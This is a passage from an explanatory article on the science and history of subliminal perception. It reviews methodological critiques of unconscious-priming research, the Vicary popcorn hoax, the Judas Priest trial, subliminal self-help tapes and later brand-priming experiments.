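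Doyen and colleagues give four requirements for a convincing awareness test. The test should take place during the priming task. It should cover any knowledge that could produce the priming effect, and it should be at least as sensitive to that knowledge as the priming measure is. The answers should not depend on what participants think the experimenter wants to hear. These requirements conflict. If a researcher asks about the prime on every trial, participants start looking for it and may become more likely to see it. If the researcher waits until the end, participants may have forgotten what they saw.

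Many researchers have therefore tested awareness in a separate block of trials and relied on the standard argument that a priming effect with a d′ near 0 is evidence of unconscious priming. But a short test with few participants may fail to detect real awareness. Miguel Vadillo and colleagues examined this problem in a related field, where people learn to find an object faster in displays that repeat. They pooled 67 experiments in which the awareness test had given a non-significant result, and found that people were slightly but reliably aware of the repetitions. The average test had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness.

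A stricter test of awareness can cause researchers to miss unconscious perception. Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle pointed out that no test is likely to measure conscious perception alone. Someone guessing the direction of a masked arrow may also use unconscious information, so weakening the prime until people guess at chance may remove unconscious processing along with conscious processing. Researchers who study the subjective threshold have a similar reason to doubt that guessing above chance proves awareness.

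Greenwald and colleagues tried to avoid the problem without requiring anyone to have a d′ of exactly 0. They plotted each person's priming effect against that person's d′ for identifying the primes and fitted a line through the points. The line's height at a d′ of 0 estimates how much priming would remain if people could not identify the primes. It was above 0 for all three prime durations. However, noise in the awareness test can flatten a sloping line and make this estimate too high. Greenwald and colleagues replied that their lines were roughly flat, and that people could identify the primes noticeably better than chance only when the primes lasted 50 ms. The second reply is stronger, because noise could itself have flattened the lines.

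### Why selecting people who score at chance can mislead

A more common solution is to look only at participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, and to treat any priming they show as unconscious. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this method can produce apparent unconscious effects where none exist.

Suppose 200 people take part in an experiment. Half of them don't see the primes at all, have no priming effect, and get 50% right on the awareness test in the long run. The other half catch occasional glimpses, which give them a priming effect of 20 ms and a long-run accuracy of 60%. In this example, nobody has unconscious priming.

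Each person now takes an awareness test of 40 trials, and the researcher keeps everyone who gets 20 or fewer right. This keeps about 56 of the 100 people who saw nothing and about 13 of the 100 who caught glimpses, since someone who caught glimpses can still do badly by chance on only 40 trials. All 69 people in the selected group scored at chance or worse, yet their average priming effect is nearly 4 ms, which comes entirely from the 13 who caught glimpses. A test of 400 trials would exclude nearly everyone who caught glimpses.

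This is regression to the mean. An unusually low score on a noisy test is partly due to bad luck, so people with very low scores tend to be closer to average on any other measure. If both measures are in standard deviations from their averages, the expected relationship is:

expected priming score = r × awareness score

Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and priming scores had a correlation of 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.3 standard deviations below the mean for awareness, but only about a third of a standard deviation below the mean for priming. The average priming score was 101 in the whole group and still 64 among those whose awareness score was 0 or lower.

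Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), who defend unconscious processing, used simulations in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* to argue that Shanks had overestimated the error. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, a reply to them, defends his criticism. The size of the error depends on how noisy the awareness test is and how closely awareness and priming are correlated. In the example above, the average priming effect is 10 ms in the whole sample and about 4 ms in the selected group. If the selected group had shown the full 10 ms, regression alone could not have explained it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the error in each experiment before deciding how much of the priming effect it cannot explain.

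Selecting trials instead of people does not solve the problem. Many researchers keep only the trials on which participants said they saw nothing. In a conference talk, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer used signal detection theory, the theory behind d′, to show that participants may still be quite good at telling the primes apart under the conditions that produced those trials. They call this selection a sampling fallacy.

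*How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) tested these practices on new data, using word primes of different durations. Selecting data after collecting it, using small samples and relying on ordinary significance tests could lead researchers to report unconscious priming that the evidence did not support. Larger samples and direct comparisons between priming and awareness prevented this error. The researchers wrote that many past studies, including their own, had not met this standard.

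### A clear effect can carry very little information

Even without selection, the standard argument wrongly treats a clear priming effect as a sign that response times contain more information about the prime than people's guesses do. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this mistake with the weights of newborn babies.

Boys weigh slightly more than girls at birth, but the two groups overlap so much that someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time (a d′ of 0.25). Suppose a researcher weighs 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys and compares the averages. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, and its standard error is √(2/3000), or about 0.026 of a standard deviation. The difference is nearly ten times its standard error, so nobody would doubt that it is real. But the averages contain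 no better information than the guesses, because both come from the same weights.

Priming experiments also compare how often a person is right about a single prime, which the awareness test measures, with a priming effect averaged over thousands of trials. More trials make the average more precise without making any single response more informative. The online adversarial experiments also relied on averaging to detect their smallest biases.

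Meyen and colleagues put response times and people's guesses about the prime on the same scale. They label each trial "congruent" if it was faster than the participant's median response time and "incongruent" if it was slower, then count how often the labels are correct. If response times contain more information about the prime than the guesses do, the labels should be correct more often than the guesses.

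| Experiment | Correct when people judged directly | Correct when researchers used response times |
|---|---|---|
| Telling liars from truth-tellers (2014) | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Dehaene's number primes (1998) | about 54% | about 56% |
| Replication with number primes by Meyen and colleagues | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The first row comes from an experiment by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, who showed people videos of suspects and asked who was lying. People could not tell, but they responded faster to words such as "deceitful" after a masked picture of a liar. The researchers concluded that the unconscious mind detects lies better than the conscious mind does. But using those response times to pick out the liars would have given the right answer barely more than half the time. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant.

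For the third row, Meyen and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of the 1998 experiment with 24 people. The prime lasted 42 ms, and each participant completed 256 trials of each task. Responses averaged 445 ms when the prime and target were congruent and 457 ms when they were not, a highly significant difference of 12 ms. But people could also tell better than chance whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, with a d′ of 0.26. The d′ calculated from response times was 0.25.

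The original researchers found similar awareness scores of 0.2 and 0.3 but treated them as chance because neither was statistically significant. They tested only six people in one awareness task and seven in the other, none of whom took part in the priming task. When Meyen and colleagues cut their own data to seven people and 112 trials each, their result was no longer significant either.

Meyen and colleagues then reanalysed 15 influential studies, which had claimed in 44 comparisons that priming revealed more than people could report. Where they had to make assumptions, they chose ones that favoured the original claims. The published figures supported the claim in eight comparisons. In one, people did better when asked directly, and the other 35 were inconclusive. The eight supporting comparisons came from five studies, and at least two of these had used methods that make awareness look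 lower than it is. One excluded participants who were good at identifying the primes. The other made people respond to the target before they could say anything about the prime, by which time they might have forgotten it.

An inconclusive comparison does not show that the two measures were equal. The 1998 experiment's awareness tests were so small that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of the size Meyen and colleagues expected. Meyen and colleagues accept that some experiments pass their test, and give Schmidt's coloured primes as a clear example.

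Their criticism undermines the idea that people unconsciously pick up more information about a masked number than they can report when forced to guess, but it does not show that they consciously saw the number. Someone who gets 55% right may sincerely say that every answer was a guess, and a researcher who uses the subjective threshold would still call the prime unseen. For that researcher, the table shows that unseen primes weakly influence both guesses and response times, to about the same degree.

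### Can people add numbers they have not seen?

Some researchers have claimed that unconscious processing can do much more than speed up a key press. In 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could follow a masked instruction to add two masked numbers. If the masked word "add" came before a masked 2 and 3, people were quicker to recognise a visible 5 as a number. A different masked instruction removed the benefit. To produce this result, a participant would have to read the instruction, remember it, apply it to both numbers and keep the answer ready for over a second, all without awareness.

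Tal and Mudrik, in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024), tried to repeat the finding. Before the experiment began, they published their plan and other scientists reviewed it. The masked instruction, "add" or "feel", appeared for 30 ms and the pair of digits for 20 ms. A mask then stayed on the screen for 1,200 ms before the target appeared. In the original study, participants had to name the hidden pair out of all possible pairs, with a 4% chance of guessing correctly. Someone who had seen only one of the two digits could easily fail this test. Tal and Mudrik instead asked participants to choose between the real pair and one that shared no digits with it.

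For their first experiment, the researchers adjusted the contrast of the words and digits for each person to make the primes as strong as possible while keeping them invisible. Participants rated what they had seen after every trial. Of the 269 people tested, only 126 could be used. The researchers excluded 74 for identifying the primes better than chance, and others for having too few usable trials. Shanks had warned about this kind of selection, which should have made a false positive more likely, but they still found no sign of addition. In a Bayesian analysis, the response times were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

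The ratings might have distracted people, so Tal and Mudrik left them out of the second experiment, which followed the original procedure more closely. It had another 126 participants and three times as many trials per person as the original. Afterwards, people identified the hidden instruction 58% of the time and the digits 53% of the time, even on trials where they said they had seen nothing. They had clearly picked up some information about the primes, but the Bayesian analysis again favoured no effect, by a factor of between six and seven.

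Together, the two experiments had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were designed to detect, but their results don't show which step failed. People may have been unable to read the instruction, combine it with the digits, add them, or hold the result for 1.2 seconds. Holding the result that long would be surprising on its own, because Greenwald and colleagues found that masked words lose most of their effect after a tenth of a second.

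In the two experiments, participants were also slower and less consistent when they had to rate their awareness of the primes on every trial, although they made no more errors. This disruption shrank with practice. Researchers can therefore meet the first of the four requirements for an awareness test, but they may need more trials to detect a small priming effect.

Other ambitious findings are also in doubt. Liad Mudrik reported that people can unconsciously register whether an object fits its surroundings, but later, larger studies, including one of her own, did not replicate this. Critics have also challenged a widely cited 2012 paper by Asael Sklar and colleagues, which reported that people can read sentences and do sums without awareness.

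### Where the two sides agree

The critics accept that a prime people can barely see may change how they respond. Meyen and colleagues produced the effect themselves. Tal and Mudrik argue that unconscious processing is more limited in scope, but they do not reject it altogether.

Dehaene, who helped show that masked primes work, also expects them to have limits. In the theory he developed with colleagues, information becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons makes it available across the brain. Otherwise, it stays within separate specialised processes and cannot take control of behaviour. Tal and Mudrik point out that this theory predicts their negative result, and that Ric and Muller's positive result contradicted it. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene found that people could perform one arithmetic operation on a masked digit, but could not use the answer in a second operation.

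Researchers on both sides also recognise that awareness has no sharp threshold. Greenwald and colleagues noted that people with a d′ below 1 for a masked word commonly report seeing little or nothing. At a d′ of 1, a person with no preference for either answer would be right about 69% of the time. The researchers thought "marginally perceptible" described such stimuli better than "subliminal", but kept the older word because it was the usual term.

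## How did subliminal advertising come to be believed?

The popular belief that hidden messages can sell things comes largely from one experiment that nobody outside the company behind it has been able to examine. In 1957 a market researcher announced that invisible slogans had sharply raised sales at a cinema. Newspapers, politicians and broadcasters reacted within weeks, but he took five years to admit that he had almost no data. By then the story was so familiar that others could cite it as evidence for hidden words in advertisements, rock songs and self-help tapes.

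### The popcorn test

At a press conference he called in New York on 12 September 1957, James Vicary said he had spent six weeks that summer testing a special projector at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during showings of the film *Picnic*. *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990) gives the details that most later accounts repeat: the projector flashed "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3000 of a second to audiences totalling 45,699 people, and sales rose by 57.7% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

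Accounts differ on the details. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine that covered the affair that November, put the rise in popcorn sales at 57.5%. A BBC report quoted in Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015) swaps the figures and gives Coca-Cola the larger rise. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives the slogans' duration as 3 ms, nine times as long as in the other versions. Vicary never published a report against which these details could be checked.

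Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, pieced together what happened next from journals and trade magazines. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation pressed Vicary for his data and a description of his methods, but got neither. One of the most detailed accounts of the experiment appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren. Without the data, nobody could tell whether Vicary had measured the 58% rise in sales against a few quiet weeks or a less popular film, in which case it would mean very little.

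Vicary also gave demonstrations, but the machine sometimes failed, and when it worked, audiences felt little urge to obey its messages. In January 1958, members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, watched a television programme with "Eat Popcorn" flashed every five seconds. According to Appel, in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, one senator joked that he thought he wanted a hot dog. Henry Link, the president of Psychological Corporation, then challenged Vicary to a controlled test supervised by an independent research firm. Sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change.

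In a 1962 interview with *Advertising Age*, Vicary called the technique "a gimmick", as Reason (2000) reports. He said his company had done only the research it needed to apply for a patent, and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". Pratkanis takes this as a confession that Vicary made up the study to attract customers to a failing business. Vicary admits slightly less than that in the quoted words, which are consistent with a small trial of some kind but not with a six-week experiment on 45,699 people.

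### How weak was the flash?

Even if the experiment had taken place as described, the slogans would have been very hard to detect. For brief flashes, the eye adds up the light that arrives and cannot tell a short, bright flash from a longer, dimmer one. This is Bloch's law:

visibility of a brief flash depends on brightness × duration

Halving the duration therefore has the same effect as halving the brightness. The adversarial images in the 2018 experiment lasted 63 ms, about 190 times as long as a flash of 1/3000 of a second (0.33 ms). At equal brightness, the cinema slogan would deliver about 1/190 as much light as those images. Dehaene's number primes, at 43 ms, lasted about 130 times as long as the slogan.

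These ratios are only a rough guide to visibility. The eye stops adding up light after 30 to 100 ms, depending on the conditions. If it stopped at 40 ms, the 63 ms image would have a 120-fold advantage instead of a 190-fold one. Brightness matters as much as duration, which is why people easily see a camera flash that lasts less than a millisecond. Vicary never published the brightness of his slogans, but Silverglate describes them as dim, and the film on the same screen would have made them harder to see. The psychologist John Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, puts them well below the objective threshold, meaning that viewers could not have detected them even by guessing.

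An experiment by Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle, described in National Academies Press' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from a scientific committee's review, suggests how much influence a subliminal message would have. People named a patch of colour after seeing a masked colour word, such as "blue" or "green". When the mask followed the word by about 56 ms, they said they could not see the word, but they picked it correctly from four choices 66% of the time, and a matching word sped up their responses by about 40 ms. When the mask followed after about 30 ms, their accuracy fell to 25%, the chance level, and the priming effect shrank to less than 10 ms. The word lost nearly all its influence once people could no longer detect it, even though they only had to name a colour rather than go and buy something.

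In 1957 some FCC engineers pointed out that a television half-frame, which they put at 1/30 of a second, lasted about a hundred times as long as Vicary's flash. They expected viewers to notice a message even if they could not read it. Vicary said he had found a way round this problem but would not describe it. He also said the messages would affect only viewers who were psychologically receptive, which gave him an explanation for any failed test.

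### "Phone Now"

In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) tested the technique by flashing "Phone Now" 352 times during *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night programme. According to National Academies Press, viewers had heard about the popcorn study and knew a test was under way, but they didn't know what the message was. Telephone company records showed no increase in calls, and nobody phoned the station.

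The CBC also asked viewers to guess the message. Nearly 500 wrote in, and none guessed correctly. Pratkanis reports that almost half of them said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. In a slightly different account he wrote with two colleagues in 1990, almost half felt compelled to "do something" and many wanted to eat or drink.

Unlike the telephone records, which measured the message's effect, the letters show only what viewers thought it had done. They are weaker evidence, because viewers who felt something were probably more likely to write, and many people are hungry on a Sunday evening anyway. But the feelings viewers described matched Vicary's slogans rather than the words on the screen. Viewers most likely expected to feel hungry or thirsty and then noticed any sign of it.

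### Regulators acted before they had evidence

Public alarm began well before these tests. On 5 October 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, asked why a device that could sell popcorn could not also sell politicians. He suggested attaching the device to the next nuclear bomb to be tested. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the FCC, and some people told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, that they feared foreign brainwashing. *Time* reported that all three national networks denied having used the technique.

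The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the law forbade the commission to censor programmes but allowed it to review a station's record when the station's licence came up for renewal. The commission issued a public notice on the subject in November 1957. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's own regulator, barred subliminal messages in its television code from 1958. Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising. In Congress, two representatives introduced bills against it in 1958 and one of them tried again in 1959, but none of the bills got out of committee.

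American officials had only limited powers. Silverglate explains that the FCC could penalise a broadcaster only for a message the broadcaster knew about, and the FTC could act against an advertiser only if the message was unfair competition or a deceptive practice. In a second notice, in 1974, the FCC declared subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest and added: "Whether effective or not such broadcasts are intended to be deceptive." FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that federal broadcasting rules still referred to this notice in January 2025.

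The FCC's argument is sound even if no subliminal message has ever worked, because it rests on the broadcaster's intention. But someone who hears that governments banned a technique could easily assume they had evidence that it was dangerous. One commissioner had said of it, "I don't think it works." Some officials were more hopeful. In 1978, the police let a television station in Wichita, Kansas, flash "Now call the chief" during a report about a serial killer. He did not turn himself in, and the police did not catch him until 2005.

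### Why the story outlived the confession

Nine months after Vicary's announcement, 41% of Americans surveyed had already heard of subliminal advertising. By the early 1980s, 81% had, and more than 68% of those people, or over half of everyone surveyed, thought it worked. *The Answer is No*, by Rogers and Seiler, reports that at least three-quarters of American adults believed advertisers used it on purpose. For their own study, Rogers and Seiler surveyed people in the industry, who denied doing so.

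Claims of this kind predate Vicary. In 1900 the psychologist Knight Dunlap reported that shadows too faint to see could produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which angled lines at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. Two pairs of researchers failed to replicate this in 1907 and 1908, but a 1913 advertising textbook still presented Dunlap's result as proof that subliminal influence was a powerful tool. In 1931 Joseph Bressler found that the illusion became more common as the angled lines came closer to being visible, so some of Dunlap's participants may have glimpsed them.

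Pratkanis sees the same sequence in every later wave of interest. Someone reports an effect, other people fail to reproduce it, and the public remembers the original report. In each wave, people also cite evidence from the previous one. When he asked a manufacturer of subliminal tapes for proof that they worked, the man asked whether Pratkanis had heard of the popcorn study. Other companies sent lists of laboratory priming studies, which don't show whether a tape can cure insomnia.

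Scholars could make similar mistakes. Silverglate wrote in a law journal that three methods of subliminal stimulation had shown "strong behavioral effects", and cited a 1982 article by the psychologist Timothy Moore. In a later footnote, he cited the same article for the view that much research contradicts the supposed influence of subliminal suggestions. His source for the popcorn figures was a book by Wilson Bryan Key, the best-known believer in subliminal advertising.

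Brannon and Brock, in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, suggest that belief in subliminal advertising also gives people an excuse. Someone who regrets buying cigarettes or an expensive gadget can blame an advertiser's secret methods. They admit that this is speculation but point out that it can be tested. If they are right, people should suspect subliminal influence most often in advertisements for products that disappoint them or harm their health.

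### Words in the ice cubes

Key, a former professor at the University of Western Ontario, published *Subliminal Seduction* in 1973 and followed it with three more books. He claimed that advertisers hid sexual words and pictures in print advertisements to arouse people without their knowledge. He said that the word "sex" appeared in the ice cubes of an advertisement for Gilbey's gin and was baked into Ritz crackers. When questioned in court about his belief in the cracker claim, he said that the word was on both sides.

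He supported these claims with his own studies. He showed the gin advertisement to more than a thousand people, and 62% said it made them feel "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". But he did not show anyone the same advertisement without the supposed word, so he could not tell whether the word had any effect. The picture of a cold drink alone might have put as many people in that mood, or more.

Another of his examples was an advertisement showing four types of rum, in which he found the words "u buy" printed backwards. About 80% of his students preferred the rum with the words, and he concluded that they must have read them unconsciously. Vokey points out that this rum came in a larger bottle and a fancier glass, was darker than the others, and had "extra special" written on its label. Vokey showed the advertisement to dozens of colleagues and students, and none of them could find the hidden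 words.

Vokey and his colleague Don Read ran the comparison that Key had left out. They made three versions of a set of holiday photographs, one with the word "sex" hidden three or four times in each picture, one with a hidden three-letter nonsense syllable, and one unaltered. Viewers saw an equal number of each kind and then took a memory test. Nobody noticed the hidden words, although people could see them once someone pointed them out. Adversarial perturbations are sometimes visible but unnoticed in the same way. People remembered the "sex" pictures no better than the others, either immediately or two days later.

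This design let Vokey and Read establish that the hidden word was present and then test separately whether it affected viewers. Key had treated each sighting of a word as evidence that it did. The experiment measured only memory, so it does not directly rule out an effect on mood or purchases, but it fairly tested Key's specific claim that embedded words make advertisements more memorable.

### The Judas Priest trial

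In the summer of 1990 a judge in Reno, Nevada, considered whether a hidden phrase on a record could have contributed to a suicide. In December 1985 Raymond Belknap, 18, and James Vance, 20, spent an afternoon drinking beer, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, an album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap killed himself that day. Vance attempted suicide but survived with severe injuries, and died in 1988. Their families sued the band and its record company, CBS Records.

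Vance had at first blamed lyrics that anyone could hear. But in 1988 a California court dismissed a similar case against the singer Ozzy Osbourne because the right to free speech protected his lyrics. Vokey, who testified for the defence in Reno, thinks this may be why the families' lawyers turned to hidden messages. They alleged that the album contained several backward messages and a forward one, "Do it", in the song "Better by You, Better than Me". The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020) reports seven alleged "Do it" commands.

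Before the trial, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that free speech did not protect subliminal messages. He reasoned that people cannot weigh, answer or avoid a message if they do not know it is there. The ruling helped the families' case because it gave a hidden "do it" less legal protection than one everybody could hear.

The defence had evidence about the backward messages from earlier experiments by Vokey and Read. People who heard speech played backwards could tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman, but not what the speaker was saying. If the researchers told them which words to expect, they often heard those words. For instance, "Jesus loves you" played backwards can sound like "we smell sausage" to people who have been told to expect it. When Vokey and Read played recordings with deliberately reversed messages, they found no sign that the meaning affected listeners, consciously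 or otherwise.

The trial therefore focused on "Do it". Whitehead accepted that the sounds were on the record. Ultimate Classic Rock quotes him as saying that people could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them. Phoenix New Times reports that an expert for the band traced them to a chance combination of breathing and guitar strums. Howard Shevrin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, testified that the message could have contributed to the suicide.

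Whitehead found in favour of the band and CBS Records. Vokey attributes the verdict to a lack of proof that anyone had put the message there on purpose, and Brannon and Brock complain that it left open whether such a message could cause a suicide. However, *Are subliminal messages legal?* quotes a passage of the ruling in which Whitehead wrote that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli could lead to conduct "of this magnitude", and that the strongest evidence showed nothing beyond "anxiety, distress or tension". He treated the presence of the sound, the intention behind it and its effect as separate questions, and found only that the sound was present.

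### Self-help tapes with swapped labels

Companies sold hidden words as therapy while lawyers in Reno argued that they could kill. Americans spent about $50 million on subliminal tapes in 1987. A typical tape played music or ocean waves, and the manufacturer said that it also carried encouraging messages too quiet to hear. One company offered more than a hundred programmes, including tapes for better bowling and separate tapes for people who did and did not want a divorce.

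Merikle examined tapes from four companies and found no sign of speech in about 40 spectrograms, which are charts of the sound frequencies in a recording. In case listeners could hear something the charts missed, he also asked people to distinguish a tape with messages from an otherwise identical one without them. They could not do so reliably, which makes it unlikely that such tapes could teach anyone self-confidence.

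Many customers nevertheless said that the tapes had helped them. Anthony Greenwald, who later led the word-priming experiments with very short response windows, tested this claim with three colleagues in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They gave commercial tapes to 237 people who wanted either a better memory or higher self-esteem. Some people received a correctly labelled tape, while others received a memory tape labelled "self-esteem" or the reverse. Neither the participants nor the staff dealing with them knew which recordings they had.

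| Label on the tape | Actual recording | What listeners tended to think had improved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | Self-esteem | Self-esteem |
| Self-esteem | Memory | Self-esteem |
| Memory | Memory | Memory |
| Memory | Self-esteem | Memory |

The researchers could test whether the hidden messages worked by comparing people whose tapes had the same label but different recordings, and test what the label did by comparing people with the same recording but different labels. An ordinary trial with correctly labelled tapes would have mixed the two effects.

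Participants took tests of memory and self-esteem, listened to their tapes every day for about a month, and then took the tests again. Neither recording produced the effect its manufacturer claimed. But more than a third of the participants, and about half in the first of the study's three experiments, believed they had improved in the way the label promised. Pratkanis, one of the four researchers, calls this an "illusory placebo effect", because people's expectations changed their opinion of their memory or confidence without changing their scores to match.

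The National Academies committee suggests two further reasons for the customers' enthusiasm. Someone who buys a tape has decided to change, and that decision may itself help. The committee compares this to going to the beach for an hour every day to make friends, which might well work, though not because of anything about the beach. People who have spent money and several weeks on a tape may also not want to admit that they wasted both.

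On average, participants' scores for both memory and self-esteem rose over the month, whichever tape they had. The researchers describe this as a general placebo effect, although some of the rise may have come from taking similar tests twice. A customer who measured his own memory before and after using a memory tape could therefore have found a real improvement and wrongly credited the hidden messages.

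## Does subliminal persuasion hold up in later tests?

Only a narrow version of subliminal persuasion has experimental support, and that support is weak. In several small experiments since 2002, a hidden word or brand name influenced which product people chose if they already needed such a product and chose soon afterwards. Other tests of the same idea found no clear effect. Attempts to confirm that flashed words can create hidden attitudes have failed, as have independent replications of social priming, even though its cues are usually visible.

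### Why a need seemed necessary

Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, asked why masked primes seemed to work in the laboratory while commercial subliminal tapes did nothing. They suspected that earlier attempts at persuasion had ignored what people already wanted. Nobody could function if they pursued every goal that came to mind, so a reminder of thirst should affect only someone who is thirsty. Thirst alone may not be enough to make someone drink, because people usually have several goals at once. According to this theory, the prime gives drinking a higher priority.

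In their first study, 81 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada went without food and drink for three hours and then ate some cookies. Half of them could drink as much water as they wanted, and the rest got none. All the students then sorted strings of letters into words and non-words on a computer. Before 26 of the 39 strings, a prime appeared for about 16 milliseconds (ms), followed by a row of x's for 102 ms. The primes were "thirst" and "dry" for half the students, and "pirate" and "won" for the others. Finally, the students tasted two very sweet drinks. After they left, the researchers measured how much they had drunk.

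Thirsty students drank more if they had received the thirst words, although they did not report feeling thirstier. The words made no detectable difference to students who had drunk water. This pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that thirst was necessary, because the prime's effect was not significantly larger in thirsty students than in the others (p = 0.15). Strahan and colleagues relied instead on a comparison they had planned in advance, which found a significant difference between thirsty students who got the thirst words and the other three groups combined.

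To check that the words were subliminal, the researchers asked 46 other people to pick the flashed word from four options. These participants picked the thirst words 24.6% of the time when the words had appeared and 26.1% of the time when they had not. Chance would give 25%. Because the check used different people, it doesn't show what the students in the main study could see.

The second study tested persuasion on 35 thirsty students, who saw advertisements for two invented sports drinks. One advertisement presented Super-Quencher as the best drink for quenching thirst, and the other presented PowerPro as the best for restoring electrolytes. The students could then divide nine discount coupons between the two drinks. Of those primed with thirst words, 76% took more coupons for Super-Quencher than for PowerPro, compared with 42% of those primed with neutral words. With about 17 people in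 each group, the difference is roughly six people.

Two follow-up studies, with 69 and 57 participants, gave smaller differences. Across all three studies, 70% of people who received the thirst words preferred Super-Quencher, compared with 50% of those who received neutral words. A final experiment with 90 students replaced thirst with sadness. Flashing a sad face for 16 ms made an advertisement for a cheerful band more persuasive, but only to students who expected to work with another person and so had a reason to improve their mood.

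One of the follow-ups also compared hidden words with visible ones. When the thirst words stayed on the screen for 300 ms, 66% of people preferred Super-Quencher, against 64% when the words lasted 16 ms, so hiding the words made them no more persuasive in this experiment. Strahan and colleagues concluded that people need to recognise an influence to resist it, and that seeing a word isn't enough for them to recognise its influence.

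### From "thirst" to "Lipton Ice"

Strahan and colleagues used hidden words to strengthen an advertisement that people could see. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, came closer to the popcorn story by flashing the name of a product. While participants did a visual detection task, "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, appeared 25 times for 23 ms each. A control group got "Npeic Tol", a jumble of nearly the same letters. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a common mineral water, and said how much they intended to drink each one. The brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

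In the first experiment, the researchers asked about thirst after the choice, so people who had just chosen a drink might have described themselves as thirstier. To avoid this problem in the second experiment, they gave half the participants a salty sweet before the task. Again, the brand name affected only the thirsty people.

Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, criticised how Karremans and colleagues had checked awareness of the primes. Karremans's team had asked a separate group to report the hidden word, instead of giving the participants themselves the more sensitive task of choosing between two possible primes. In other studies, some people had identified primes shown for only 17 ms.

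Bermeitinger and colleagues made these changes in a new experiment with 64 people at Saarland University in Germany. Participants played a computer game in which a small figure jumped to catch banknotes. One of two invented logos for dextrose pills, which people take to help them concentrate, flashed for 10 ms about every three to six seconds. During breaks, players could take pills from two bowls, each labelled with one of the logos. Half the participants received one logo and half the other, so a general preference for one design could not explain the result. Tired players ate more pills from the bowl with the flashed logo, but alert players did not.

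This experiment measured what people ate rather than what they said they would drink, and it extended the idea from thirst to tiredness. However, the researchers measured tiredness with two questions about how participants felt rather than controlling who was tired, so tired and alert players may also have differed in other ways.

### How long the influence lasts, and when it disappears

If brand priming works, it should have little effect on people who would have chosen the brand anyway. Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and two colleagues studied brand habits in 2011. According to the website Changing Minds, thirsty people tended to choose a flashed brand if they normally liked it less. An advertiser might therefore gain more from a rival's customers than from its own loyal ones, but only if those customers were thirsty.

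Verwijmeren and colleagues then tested whether people could protect themselves. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which 173 students received a 17 ms flash of "7-up" or "Nestea", or no brand name. The researchers warned half of those who received a brand name that a subliminal message was coming and could affect them. All the students then made a hypothetical choice between the two drinks. The researchers report in *Warning* (2013) that the warning reduced the effect. Although nobody can inspect a word they have not seen, a warned person can still be suspicious of a sudden preference and think again about which drink they usually buy.

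Time also seems to weaken the effect. In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) found that flashing the name of a less popular brand increased thirsty people's intention to buy it instead of the market leader. In a simulated shop, the hidden name also influenced which brand thirsty people chose. A third study with the same basic design added 15 minutes between the prime and the choice, and the effect disappeared. The delay is a plausible explanation, but because it was tested in a separate study, the missing effect could also be due to chance.

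It is surprising that the effects lasted long enough to be found. In response-time experiments, the effects of masked words faded after about a tenth of a second, whereas Strahan's students had to fill in questionnaires before choosing their coupons. Repeating the prime 25 times might have made the effect last longer, as might a need that kept the idea active. Or some of the positive results may have been due to chance.

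*Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) measured how long the effect of a brand prime lasts. The researchers showed people familiar logos for 17 ms between masks, then asked them whether a string of letters was a word. The table gives the results for 24 people who saw the logos under conditions the researchers called "minimally conscious".

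| Time from logo to word | Speedup for the brand's own name, such as McDonald's | Speedup for a related word, such as "hamburger" |
|---|---|---|
| 334 ms | 55 ms | 21 ms |
| 1 second | 39 ms | 6 ms (not significant) |
| 5 seconds | 26 ms | 12 ms (not significant) |

The logo still helped people recognise the brand's name after five seconds, much longer than the usual limit. Its effect on related words was clear only at the shortest gap. A second experiment found lasting effects even from logos that the researchers considered unconscious. However, recognising "McDonald's" a little faster is different from wanting a hamburger, and five seconds is much shorter than 15 minutes.

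### Tests outside the original laboratories

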